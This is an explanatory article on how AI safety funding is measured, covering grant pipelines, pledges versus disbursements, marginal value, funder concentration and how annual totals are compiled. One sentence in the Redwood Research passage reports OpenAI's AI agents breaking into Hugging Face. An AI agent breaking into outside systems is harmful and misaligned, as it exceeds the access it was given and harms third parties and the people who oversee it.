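# Funding data in AI safety: measuring what comes in, what is available and what is expected

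## How money reaches AI safety work and where it can be counted

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, especially those more capable than today's. People in the field run experiments on AI models, work out how to supervise them, advise governments and train newcomers. Some work inside AI companies, while many others work at universities and non-profits, which depend on grants. A few very rich donors have supplied most of the grant money, and the sums have grown fast. In September 2026 the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, expected to commit over $1 billion that year to technical safety research, security and training new people, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

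Funding data are the records and estimates of this money. Donors, foundations, grantmakers and recipients all produce them, and each counts the money at a different moment. One correct figure for a year can therefore be several times larger than another.

### From a fortune to a salary

The best-documented route begins with Facebook shares. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures. They have given away more than $5 billion through it, and it has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna. Coefficient Giving, co-founded by the couple and called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, finds and judges grants for the foundation. Its *Who We Are* page describes the arrangement as "outsourced foundation staff".

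Coefficient Giving's grantmakers look for people and organisations worth funding, and its *Grantmaking Process* sets out the usual stages. An investigator talks to a possible recipient, then spends one to three months on research, which takes about 20 hours of the recipient's time. Senior staff read the investigator's case and decide, often within a week or two, whether to approve the grant conditionally.

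No money has moved at this point. Coefficient's grantmakers work for a company, Coefficient Giving LLC, that recommends grants but usually doesn't pay them. Other legal entities run their own checks and make the payments. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists four kinds: the Good Ventures Foundation, a public charity, a separate Action Fund, and donor-advised funds. Much of this variety is due to US tax law. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may do only limited lobbying, while an advocacy group under section 501(c)(4), such as the Action Fund, may lobby freely.

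A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, the charity has legal control of the money once the donor pays it in, and the donor can only advise on its use. The charity has no legal deadline for paying the money out, so a gift can be legally complete years before any AI safety organisation receives any of it.

More than 99.5% of grants that receive conditional approval are later funded. According to Coefficient Giving, the median wait between approval and payment in 2024 was 22 days for US non-profits and 76 days for foreign universities. At that median, a foreign university whose grant was approved on 15 December would be paid around 1 March, so the grant would fall in one year if counted by approval and in the next if counted by payment.

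The recipient then spends the money, mostly on specialists' time and computing power. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, received a $36.6 million grant on Coefficient's recommendation in November 2025. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI asked outsiders to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days alongside two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Part of the money goes on rent and administration. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* caps such indirect costs at 10% of direct costs for universities and typically 15% for others, so a university receiving $1.1 million may spend at most $100,000 of it on them.

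Some money passes through a second funder before it reaches AI safety work. Good Ventures lists on its website a grant of $25,649,888 over three years to BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people for AI safety work. BlueDot also makes grants, and had awarded $9.15 million across 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from a small funding platform. BlueDot has other backers, so outsiders can't tell whose dollars ended up in which grant, but anyone who adds Coefficient's grants to BlueDot's will probably count some dollars twice. Adding Coefficient's list to Good Ventures' list is worse, because the same grants can appear on both. Manifund warns of such repeats in its own table and judges that they don't change the big picture. That is fair while BlueDot's expected $11 million for 2026 is small next to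 Coefficient's $1 billion, but it would be a poor assumption for someone totalling small grants to individuals.

The chain can be even longer. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants from 2017, drew about 40% of its 2022 income from Open Philanthropy. *Closing the LTFF* explains that when the fund's managers decided to close it in August 2026, they sent up to three-quarters of the remaining balance mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that pools money from several funders. The rest went to a successor fund. The same dollar could therefore appear in Open Philanthropy's grants, the pooled round's total and the final recipient's accounts.

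### Stock, flow, pledge, commitment and disbursement

A hypothetical example shows how much the figures can differ. A donor owns shares worth $100 million on 1 January 2026. She announces that she will give $30 million to AI safety over the next ten years. In March she moves $10 million into a donor-advised fund. In June the fund approves a three-year, $3 million grant to a research group on a grantmaker's advice, and in July it pays the first $1 million. By 31 December the group has spent $400,000.

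| What one counts | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| The donor's shares on 1 January | $100 million | Stock |
| Her announcement | $30 million | Pledge |
| Her transfer to the donor-advised fund | $10 million | Flow, but not yet to the field |
| The grant approved in June | $3 million | Commitment |
| The payment in July | $1 million | Disbursement |
| The group's costs by 31 December | $0.4 million | Spending by the recipient |

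A stock is capital held at one moment, while a flow is money that moves during a period, so a flow figure needs a start and end date. The last four rows of the table are different kinds of flow, so "she gave $10 million to AI safety in 2026" and "she gave $1 million" are both defensible.

A pledge is a stated intention to give, and its legal force varies. Journal of Accountancy's *Revenue recognition at not-for-profits* explains that a charity records revenue when a donor signs a binding promise, but not when the donor signs a card saying what they intend to give. A commitment is a grant that the funder has approved and promised to a named recipient. OECD's *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance*, written for government aid, requires a firm written obligation backed by the necessary funds. Disbursement, also in the OECD's usage, is the release of the money to the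 recipient.

Commitments need care because they often cover several years. In an example from the accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies, a foundation promises $500,000 over five years, without conditions. Under US accounting rules, it records the whole amount as an expense in the year of the promise and nothing in the next four. The same thing happens in tallies of AI safety grants. In its September 2026 post, Coefficient Giving reported recommending $68 million over three years (about $23 million a year) for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood. A total built from commitments will jump in a year of large renewals and may then drop, even though nothing changes for the staff those grants pay for.

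People in the field also use the word "committed" loosely. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reported that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the AI company OpenAI, had committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience" without saying how quickly it would grant the money. That is a pledge, because it has no recipients or timetable. Coefficient Giving tells its grantees that they have "formally committed" money once they have a contract to spend it, even if they haven't paid the bill. For grants tied to a project, it wants back whatever the grantee has neither spent nor committed by the end date, unless it agrees to an extension, so the amount disbursed can exceed the project's final cost.

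In its first large year of grantmaking, the OpenAI Foundation paid out much less than it pledged, announced or approved. In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). By late September it had announced $815 million, approved agreements for more than $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million, according to press reporting that Manifund relays. These figures cover all its programmes, not only AI safety. The foundation also held OpenAI equity, valued at about $130 billion in Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). It measures its $1 billion goal in approved agreements, so it could meet the goal before paying out most of the money.

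Recipients also report funding, but they count it differently from funders. In January 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI announced that it had secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, enough to grow from 15 researchers to over 30 within a year. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, including Coefficient. The announcement is useful because it gathers in one place what the five funders would list separately, but adding its total to their lists would count the same money twice.

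### The kinds of funder

Coefficient Giving now also directs money from donors other than Good Ventures. This came to over $200 million in 2025 across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Other organisations advise donors but have no dominant funder. Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, designs giving strategies for people who give at least $1 million a year. It moves most money by recommending grants, though it also runs its own funds. Its clients make the recommended grants themselves, so these are harder to trace than grants from a foundation that publishes a list. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and focuses much of its work on Asia and Europe.

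The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started in 2019 and long relied on funding from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. It distributes money through a formal procedure called the S-Process, which Lightcone Commons has adapted. Evaluators rank the applicants, each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and funders who want to support the same project split the cost. Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026 and, according to Manifund, supplied $29.0 million of the $63.1 million recommended in the main round. Counts by donor should therefore add that sum to what he gives through Good Ventures, since crediting the whole round to Tallinn would misattribute almost half of it.

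Small-grant funds serve individuals and new projects. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) typically made grants of $10,000 to $150,000, and its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, makes grants in the same range. On Manifund, people post proposals publicly, and donors or "regrantors" (people a donor has given a budget to distribute) can fund them within days. About $7 million went through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026.

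Company foundations are newer at this scale, and the OpenAI Foundation is the main example. Companies also give in kind. In October 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years. Laboratories cannot use this kind of support to pay salaries.

Governments fund research through grants and their own institutes. In the United States, two federal agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million, but not all of it is government funding, because its backers include philanthropic funders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Manifund could find no breakdown for at least one of these backers.

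Finally, AI companies pay their own safety teams out of revenue or money from investors. No grant is involved, so this spending doesn't appear in lists of grants. Estimates of it start from guesses about how many people work on safety and what each one costs.

### What counts as AI safety

No authority defines the field of AI safety, and funders define it differently. A narrow definition covers only research meant to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI, such as people losing control of a system. A wider one adds policy work and the training of new staff. A still wider one includes biosecurity, on the grounds that AI could help someone build a biological weapon. The widest definitions also include work on the fairness, privacy and general reliability of systems already in use.

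In the interview with Stanford PACS, Tuna describes Coefficient's AI safety work fairly broadly, including journalism, think tanks and recruitment as well as testing models for dangerous abilities. The Transformative AI Fund will pay for biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The OpenAI Foundation groups biological defences, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people under AI resilience. It had not published its list of grants by 1 November 2026, so nobody outside can yet separate the funding for each. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation for scientific research, spends much of its AI money on speeding up AI or putting it to good use, and Manifund counts only $10 million of the foundation's 2025 giving as AI safety.

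Grant titles and categories are not enough to count AI safety funding accurately. The BlueDot grant is meant to build a workforce for "transformative AI", but Good Ventures files it under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, so a search by category for AI would miss $25.6 million. BlueDot's own $9.15 million includes grants for biosecurity with no separate total for each, so counting all of it as AI funding would overstate the amount.

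Coefficient's figures for 2025 show how much rides on the choice, with the same funder and the same year throughout:

| What the total includes | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $157 million |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $351 million |
| All public grants of its AI fund and its general catastrophic-risk fund | $409 million |
| All causes, including global health and farm animals | Over $1 billion |

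The first and last rows come from the CEO's letter, the second from the September 2026 post, and the third from Manifund's reading of the public grants database in October 2026. The third row has a wider scope, but it is also measured somewhat differently, because the database leaves out some grants and the staff revise it. Coefficient counts biosecurity separately, and including its $65 million would raise the second row to $416 million.

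The choice of scope affects measured growth as well as size. According to Coefficient Giving, its funding for technical AI safety alone more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The broader portfolio it reported in September 2026 roughly doubled, from $168 million to $351 million. Comparing the narrow figure for 2024 with Manifund's wide figure for 2025 would make Coefficient's funding appear to have grown almost ninefold in a year.

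## Which measures matter, and for which decisions

A funding total with a clear scope and counting rule still doesn't settle most decisions. A donor with $1 million wants to know what that money would add. A research group wants to know whether it can afford to hire, and someone choosing a career wants to know whether the field is shorter of money or of people. These questions need different measures. This section starts with the donor's question because the economics behind it explain most of the others.

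### The value of the next dollar

Suppose a donor splits a fixed budget between two projects. The last dollar given to the first project achieves eight units of good, and the last dollar given to the second achieves five. Moving one dollar from the second to the first gains three units. Each further dollar moved gains a little less, since most projects spend their first money on their best work. The gains stop once the last dollar achieves the same amount of good in both projects. Economists call the effect of one more dollar its marginal value.

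*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Emily Oehlsen, 2024) explains how Open Philanthropy applied this rule to global health. In its example, a grantmaker chooses between treating malaria in Africa and treating childhood cancer in the United States. The grantmaker funds malaria treatment first because it saves more children per dollar. It funds cancer treatment only after it has funded the best malaria work and the next dollar would save as many children in either place.

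The rule also holds across years, but a dollar saved can earn a return, so the donor should compare what a dollar does now with what the larger sum would do later. Cotton-Barratt argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that earlier work on existential risks is better, other things being equal, partly because more people will probably work on them later.

How fast the marginal value falls depends on how total value grows with spending. A common assumption is that it grows with the logarithm of spending: V = k × ln(S), where S is annual spending and k is a constant for the field. The next dollar is then worth k ÷ S, so tripling S cuts its value to a third. The table uses this formula, starting at $10 million a year, with k = 100 and S in millions.

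| Annual spending | Value added since $10 million | Value of the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0 | 10.0 |
| $30 million | 110 | 3.3 |
| $90 million | 220 | 1.1 |
| $270 million | 330 | 0.4 |

Each tripling of funding adds the same 110 units, but the first costs $20 million and the third costs $180 million. A field with $90 million a year does more good in total than it did with $30 million, but an additional dollar does only a third as much. A donor can use the same formula to split money between two fields. If k is twice as large in one field, the donor should not give that field everything, but should fund it at twice the level of the other.

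There is some evidence for this shape. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas with many unrelated problems. He points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States rose roughly in a straight line while spending grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would produce. He treats the law as a first approximation and expects it to fail in very young fields, where returns may be higher, and in very old ones, where they may be lower. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors with the number of all contributors and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones. Under a square-root pattern, tripling spending leaves the next dollar worth 58% of its former value. The one-third figure may therefore be too low for a field as young as AI safety, though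 Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting contributors is a good way to measure progress.

Funders have used different curves. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy treats returns as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 used a flatter curve for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. On that curve, marginal value is inversely proportional to spending raised to the power 0.375, so tripling spending reduces marginal value to 66% of its earlier level. According to the post, the exponent depends on how the quality of projects is distributed, so marginal value drops faster in a field with a few outstanding projects and little behind them than in one with a great many projects of similar quality.

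The Long-Term Future Fund, an AI safety funder, came close to drawing its own curve in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (August 2023). Staff ranked six months of applications by score, on a scale from −5 to +5, and added up the costs starting from the highest score. With $5 million, the fund could support every application scoring above about 2.5, and with $7.5 million, every application above 2.0. It had less than $5 million, and its threshold was 2.9.

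The fund also made up grants, similar to real ones, for each budget level. A budget of $100,000 would cover a year's stipend for a highly recommended computer science graduate studying how advanced models fail. The fund would need $10 million before it paid for a student to present a paper that its managers did not think especially useful. A donor who judged the fund by its average grant would have overrated what an extra gift could buy. The scores rank the projects but don't show how quickly value falls as the budget grows, because managers scored carefully only near the threshold and did not calculate value per dollar.

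### One field, ten figures

In an invented field, Field A, four funders commit $36 million, $12 million, $6 million and $6 million in one year. Together they hold $900 million intended for the field and employ five full-time grantmakers. One of the field's laboratories has $6 million in the bank, spends $500,000 a month more than it currently receives, and could use $10 million well next year.

| Measure | Formula | Field A |
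|---|---|---|
| Annual flow | Sum of grants committed in the year | $60 million |
| Years of funding in hand | Capital ÷ annual spending | 900 ÷ 60 = 15 years |
| Largest funder's share | Its grants ÷ annual flow | 36 ÷ 60 = 60% |
| Concentration index | Sum of the squared shares | 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42 |
| Funding bar | Lowest expected value per dollar that funders accept | 4 units |
| Room for more funding (laboratory) | What it could spend above the bar − income it expects | $10 million − $7 million = $3 million |
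| Runway (laboratory) | Cash ÷ net monthly spending | 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 months |
| Acceptance rate | Applications funded ÷ applications decided | 100 ÷ 400 = 25% |
| Time to decision | Median days from application to decision | 90 days |
| Money moved per grantmaker | Annual flow ÷ full-time grantmakers | 60 ÷ 5 = $12 million |

### How much money there is, and whose

**Annual flow** gives a rough idea of how many people a field can pay. At $200,000 a person, $60 million supports 300 people for a year. The calculation needs a list of grants with their amounts, dates and lengths. If Field A's $60 million includes one three-year grant of $18 million, and all the others last a year, spreading that grant over its term reduces the flow to $48 million, enough for 240 people.

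**Years of funding in hand** helps an organisation judge whether support could last a decade, and helps donors judge whether they are giving too slowly. The numerator is the weak part because it usually depends on the wealth of a few people and how much they intend to give to the field. The simple division also ignores investment returns. If Field A's $900 million earns 5% a year after inflation, it can pay out $60 million a year for about 28 years instead of 15. At 7% it never runs out. If the money is in one company's shares and their price halves, 15 years becomes seven and a half.

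Bridgespan, which advises non-profits and donors, reported in 2019 that American families worth over $500 million were giving away 1.2% of their wealth a year. It calculated that they would have had to give more than 11% a year to give away half their wealth within 20 years, because the rest kept growing.

**The largest funder's share** and **the concentration index** measure how exposed a field is to one donor's change of mind. The index runs from near 0, for many small funders, to 1, for a single funder. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized funders. Field A has four funders, but its index of 0.42 is equivalent to about 2.4 of equal size. An organisation can use these figures to decide how hard to look for a second funder. Calculating either measure requires knowing the original donor behind each grant, not just the grantmaker.

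You can't tell from either figure who the largest funder refuses to support. If Field A's largest funder won't pay for policy work, policy groups can apply for at most $24 million of the $60 million. Benjamin Todd described a real case around the end of 2024 in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. More than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, which had stopped funding several kinds of work. Todd, who had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, estimated that groups doing that work faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in that round. A smaller donor could look for good grants among these groups, even if the field overall had plenty of money.

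### What counts as worth funding

**The funding bar** comes closest to measuring what the marginal dollar achieves. Oehlsen describes how Open Philanthropy used one in global health. Staff estimated what the least effective dollar they expected to spend would achieve, approved grants that beat that estimate, and otherwise saved the money. If they kept failing to find grants above the bar, they lowered it. Founders can use the bar to judge whether a project is likely to attract money, and donors can use it to decide whether to give now or wait.

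In global health, Open Philanthropy set its numerical bar for grants at slightly over 2,000 in mid-2025, up from 1,000 in 2021. At that level, each dollar granted must do as much good as giving about $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. On the same scale, a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year counts as 100, so a grant has to do about 20 times as much good per dollar as giving that person cash.

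AI safety funders have no equivalent unit in common. An evaluator would have to estimate how much a research project lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and two careful people could differ by a factor of ten or more. One funder's score of 2.9 cannot be compared with another's estimate of risk reduced per million dollars. As a practical substitute, the Long-Term Future Fund published lightly fictionalised versions of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, so donors could judge whether they wanted to fund more work of that kind.

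**Room for more funding** is how much more money one organisation could spend on work that meets the bar. To estimate it, a donor needs the organisation's budget at several levels of income, an estimate of what each additional amount would achieve, and a forecast of what others will give. The forecast is easy to get wrong. If two donors each fill the laboratory's $3 million gap, the second gift funds work below the bar or goes unspent.

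It's tempting to read an unfilled gap as a funder's verdict on the organisation, but there are other explanations. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who posts as lukeprog (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, was asked why groups that his employer rated highly still lacked money. He gave four possible reasons:

- The group wants a wider mix of funders, and money from elsewhere is harder to find.
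- It could do useful things with more money, but they fall below Coefficient's bar.
- Its needs have grown since its last grant, and staff can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
- Its renewal is waiting for someone to look at it.

Only the second is a judgement about the next dollar. Melanie Basnak, another grantmaker, funds groups that raise money for effective charities and makes a similar point about partial grants. Her team often pays only a set share of a group's budget so that the group will find other supporters. It still assesses the full budget, and makes a partial grant only if the whole budget meets its standard.

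An organisation uses its **runway** to decide when to start raising money and whether it can hire. The cash figure should leave out money that a donor has restricted to other purposes. Runway also depends on planned growth. If the laboratory doubles its net spending, its 12 months become six. An average across a field is of little use, because one organisation's five years of cash does not help another that will run out in March.

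A short runway can affect people's work long before the money runs out. Matuschak's *Shadows of the future, after Michael Nielsen* describes how researchers and artists on grants of around two years may hold back from a really new approach because they know they will soon have to satisfy more conventional funders. A field can look fully funded on every other measure while short runways lead its researchers to choose safe projects.

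### How well applications turn into grants

**The acceptance rate** helps applicants decide whether to spend a week on a proposal and how much they need a backup plan. It is easy to calculate, but it is also easy to read too much into it. The Long-Term Future Fund approved 263 of 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023, or 30%. Coefficient Giving's first call for proposals from groups that promote effective giving drew about 40 applications in 2025 and led to 11 recommended grants, or roughly 28%, according to Coefficient Giving's *Going bigger*. The rates are almost the same, although the first funder was mostly paying individuals to work on long-term risks and the second was choosing among organisations that raise money for charity. A funder that advertises widely may get many weak applications and report a low rate without rejecting any good ones, while a funder that invites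 only people it already likes will report a high rate even if its budget is tiny.

**Time to decision** helps applicants work out when to apply so that they don't run out of money. If Field A's funders take a median of 90 days to decide and another 30 to pay, the laboratory should apply with at least four months of cash left, and preferably more, because half of decisions take longer than the median. Funders should include undecided applications when they calculate the median. Otherwise the data leave out the slowest cases, and a funder with a growing backlog can appear to decide quickly.

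**Money moved per grantmaker** is relevant to whether a funder should hire more staff and whether someone should take such a job. Muehlhauser, who was trying to recruit, wrote in May 2026 that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. The value the person adds depends on what would have happened to that money otherwise. If a colleague would have made the same grants a month later, the new grantmaker has only made them happen a month sooner. If the money would have stayed in an account for a year, which Muehlhauser says is the usual result of one fewer hire, the contribution is much larger.

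The ratio can also favour the wrong work. Renewing a large grant moves a lot of money in a few days, while active grantmaking, where staff spot a gap and recruit someone to fill it, can take months before there is anything to fund. In its 2025 letter, Coefficient Giving reported that helping to create new grantees takes far more labour per dollar at first but can later increase the amount of good work the field can do. Many of its best grants were "deeply inframarginal", meaning far above the bar once somebody had found a founder and built something to fund.

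Marginal analysis compares what the last dollar achieves in each existing project. A funder can use it to decide how to divide money among those projects, but it doesn't count the value of working to create a better one.

### Two fields with the same total

Field B, also invented, has the same annual flow of funding as Field A, the same split among funders and the same acceptance rate. Anyone who saw only those figures would treat the two fields alike.

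| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual flow | $60 million | $60 million |
| Acceptance rate | 25% | 25% |
| Years of funding in hand | 15 | 1.5 |
| Funding bar, in units per dollar | 4 | 12 |
| Proposals worth 4 to 12 units per dollar, rejected for lack of money | None | $40 million |
| Full-time grantmakers | 5 | 20 |
| Money moved per grantmaker | $12 million | $3 million |

If each field received another $10 million, Field B could spend it this year on the best of its rejected proposals, which are worth just under 12 units per dollar, gaining almost 120 million units. In Field A, the money would be added to the $900 million already waiting for projects. It would achieve almost nothing this year, though it might eventually produce about 40 million units if the bar stays at 4 units per dollar.

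Suppose a talented founder could start a $5 million project worth 10 units per dollar. In Field A, the project would produce 50 million units with money that would otherwise have produced 20 million, a gain of 30 million. In Field B, the project falls below the bar, and funding it would take $5 million from work worth at least 60 million units, a net loss of at least 10 million. Field A therefore needs founders and grantmakers to find them, while Field B needs donors.

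### Where the idea of an overhang came from

Since before AI safety had much money, people in it have argued about which of these fields it resembles. Many early donors and researchers came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) was an early argument that the movement was short of people. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice.

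In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (July 2021), Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes, meaning only that they intended to give it, and that this sum had grown by around 37% a year since 2015. He also estimated that the movement had about 7,400 active members, and that their number had grown by 10–20% a year between 2018 and 2020. Because funding had grown faster than membership, he concluded that the "funding overhang" had widened. He warned that the figures were extremely rough and mostly off the top of his head.

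He illustrated the idea with round numbers. In 2015, donors could withdraw 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, every year forever. Employing 30% of 2,500 people at $100,000 each would cost $75 million a year, leaving $125 million. By 2021, the same withdrawal rate on $50 billion could yield $1 billion a year, and employing 30% of 7,500 people would cost $225 million, leaving $775 million.

The surplus is very sensitive to its assumptions. Todd notes that donors who wanted to spend everything over 30 years could withdraw 3–4% a year. At 4%, the 2021 surplus would be $1,775 million. But $16.5 billion of the capital belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Todd had warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value. Without that money, his 2021 calculation gives a surplus of $445 million. The surplus depends just as much on the number of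 people who could usefully be employed, which was a guess.

Todd also compared capital and spending from different dates. Donors were giving about $420 million a year, which he called just over 1% of the capital, though it is 0.9% of $46 billion, enough for 110 years at that rate. The spending estimate dated from early 2020 and relied on Open Philanthropy's average for 2017–2019, while the capital was valued in July 2021, after a boom in technology shares and cryptocurrencies. This mismatch explains some of the apparent slowness of spending. Todd's figures also cover the whole movement in mid-2021, including global health, where he thought an overhang was less obvious, so they are of little use for assessing AI safety in 2026.

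In *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*, Todd (2022) urged others to drop the term, which he had stopped using a few months after the 2021 post. He wrote that it implied there was a correct amount of money, when extra money always does some good, but less as the total grows. He preferred to talk about the bar, meaning how much good the marginal dollar does. For GiveWell's charities, the bar had gone from about 10 times as good as a cash transfer in 2015 to 7 times in 2021 and 8 times in 2022. For work on the long-term future, he guessed at a larger swing, from 10 units to 2 and then back up to 3. He thought that most decisions would stay the same if the bar changed by a factor of two, but that a change by a factor of five or ten was worth announcing.

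Cotton-Barratt wanted to keep the word "overhang". In *What I mean by "funding overhang"* (2022), he describes a flow of people willing to do projects and a flow of money to pay for them, with an overhang when the two are out of balance. In the comments on Todd's post, he distinguished the value of spending more money now from the value of having more money at all. For some key work, he thought spending more now had almost no value because no one was waiting for a grant, but having more money was still substantially valuable because good projects would come later. Conversely, he noted that when work is urgent now and money will be plentiful later, it can make sense to borrow in order to give.

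## Counting the grants made each year

Annual flow is the easiest of these measures to define, but no official body calculates it for AI safety. The yearly totals in circulation come from individuals and small organisations who gather funders' grant lists and add them up. Nearly all of them follow the same steps:

1. Collect funders' lists of grants, and estimate a total for any funder that doesn't publish one.
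2. Decide which grants are for AI safety.
3. Remove payments from one funder on the list to another, so that each dollar counts once.
4. Assign each grant to a year.
5. Add up the rest.

The adding up is trivial. Counts disagree because of the choices people make in the first four steps.

### A worked case: 2024

Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023) is a useful example because he published his spreadsheet and code and because a reader found a problem in the method. In January 2025 he updated the post to cover all of 2024. He counted funding for research on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and left out work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation.

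| Funder | AI safety grants in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | $63.6 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $13.2 million |
| US National Science Foundation, one safety programme | $10.0 million |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9 million |
| Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk | $5.0 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | $4.0 million |
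| AI Safety Fund, set up by an association of AI companies | $3.0 million |
| Manifund | $1.5 million |
| Other | $1.0 million |
| **Total** | **$111.2 million** |

These figures are historical and are not a sound basis for planning. Open Philanthropy supplied 57% of the total. The Future of Life Institute had not yet published its 2024 grants, so McAleese estimated them at $5 million based on the programmes it had announced. He left out AI companies' own safety teams and university research, which he had separately estimated at very roughly $43 million for 2023.

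### Deciding what goes on the list

In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million. McAleese left it out of his chart. The donation added to the Institute's capital, and the field gets the money only as the Institute spends it or grants it to others. Including the donation would have raised his 2021 total from about $91 million to about $756 million.

Dividing such a gift by an assumed number of years is not much safer. One reader assumed that the Institute could turn the coins into $300 million and spend it over ten years, which added $30 million to a forecast for 2024. McAleese's estimate for that year was one-sixth as much.

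Grants from the Future Fund, financed by FTX's founders, are hard to count because recipients might never receive the money or might have to give it back. The fund opened in February 2022 and closed when FTX went bankrupt in November. McAleese counted $32 million of its AI safety grants, excluding any made after 1 August because many recipients of later money had to return it to the bankrupt company. He warned that even $32 million could be too high if the fund had not paid all of it. That amount was more than a quarter of his total for 2022.

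Even a funder with good records can yield several totals. In the LTFF's report on its grants up to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund had recommended $13.0 million and paid $12.16 million. Those totals include $1.41 million for 52 grantees who had asked the fund not to report on their grants publicly. Adding up only the published write-ups would probably give less than $11 million.

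### Sorting the grants

The quickest way to classify grants is to use the funder's own labels. This misses grants such as the $25.6 million grant to BlueDot, which is filed under capacity building. It also counts grants that are only partly about AI. For example, Open Philanthropy's list headed *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* includes $2.32 million to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general.

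Some analysts instead estimate the proportion of a funder's grants that are relevant. McAleese judged that about two-thirds of the LTFF's grants concerned AI, so he counted $4.3 million of the $6.67 million it granted in 2023. This method is fast, but nobody can check the result grant by grant. Manifund's grant database, *Trace* (2026), relies mostly on AI to tag grants by cause, and Manifund warns that the tags may be wrong.

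Reading about every recipient takes longer and gives a range. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which twelve evaluators in three tracks advised Jaan Tallinn on grants. An outside analyst then looked at the websites of all 89 recommended organisations and assigned each to one or two causes. The minimum for a cause counts only grants to organisations that clearly work mainly on it. The maximum adds the full grant to every other organisation that does some work on it, which assumes Tallinn meant all of that money for the cause.

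| Cause | Minimum | Maximum | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.2 million | $30.6 million | $29.4 million |
| Biosecurity | $2.3 million | $2.9 million | $2.6 million |
| Other catastrophic risks | $0.03 million | $0.3 million | $0.2 million |
| Everything else | $1.3 million | $2.9 million | $2.1 million |

The midpoint estimate is that AI received 86% of about $34 million, with a range of 82% to 89%. The range is narrow because few of the larger grants went to organisations with mixed work. The analyst considered only each organisation's previous two years of work, since many had moved into AI. That is sensible for a single round, but it makes comparison with older counts harder. McAleese classed $13.2 million of SFF's $19.9 million as AI safety in 2024, or 66%. Some of the rise to 86% is probably real, and some may come from two people classifying grants differently.

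### Removing money that appears twice

In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF $3.1 million, and the LTFF made grants of $6.67 million. Adding the two amounts gives $9.77 million, but the people doing the work received only $6.67 million. The double counting can be corrected by subtracting the $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy's total, as McAleese did, or from the LTFF's. Subtracting it from both leaves $3.57 million, which is too low by the same $3.1 million that the uncorrected sum is too high.

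The correction also depends on how the counter classified the original payment. In 2025, Open Philanthropy granted $602,000 for the running costs of EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation, and filed the grant under capacity building. A count restricted to grants labelled as AI never included that money, so subtracting it would make the total too low.

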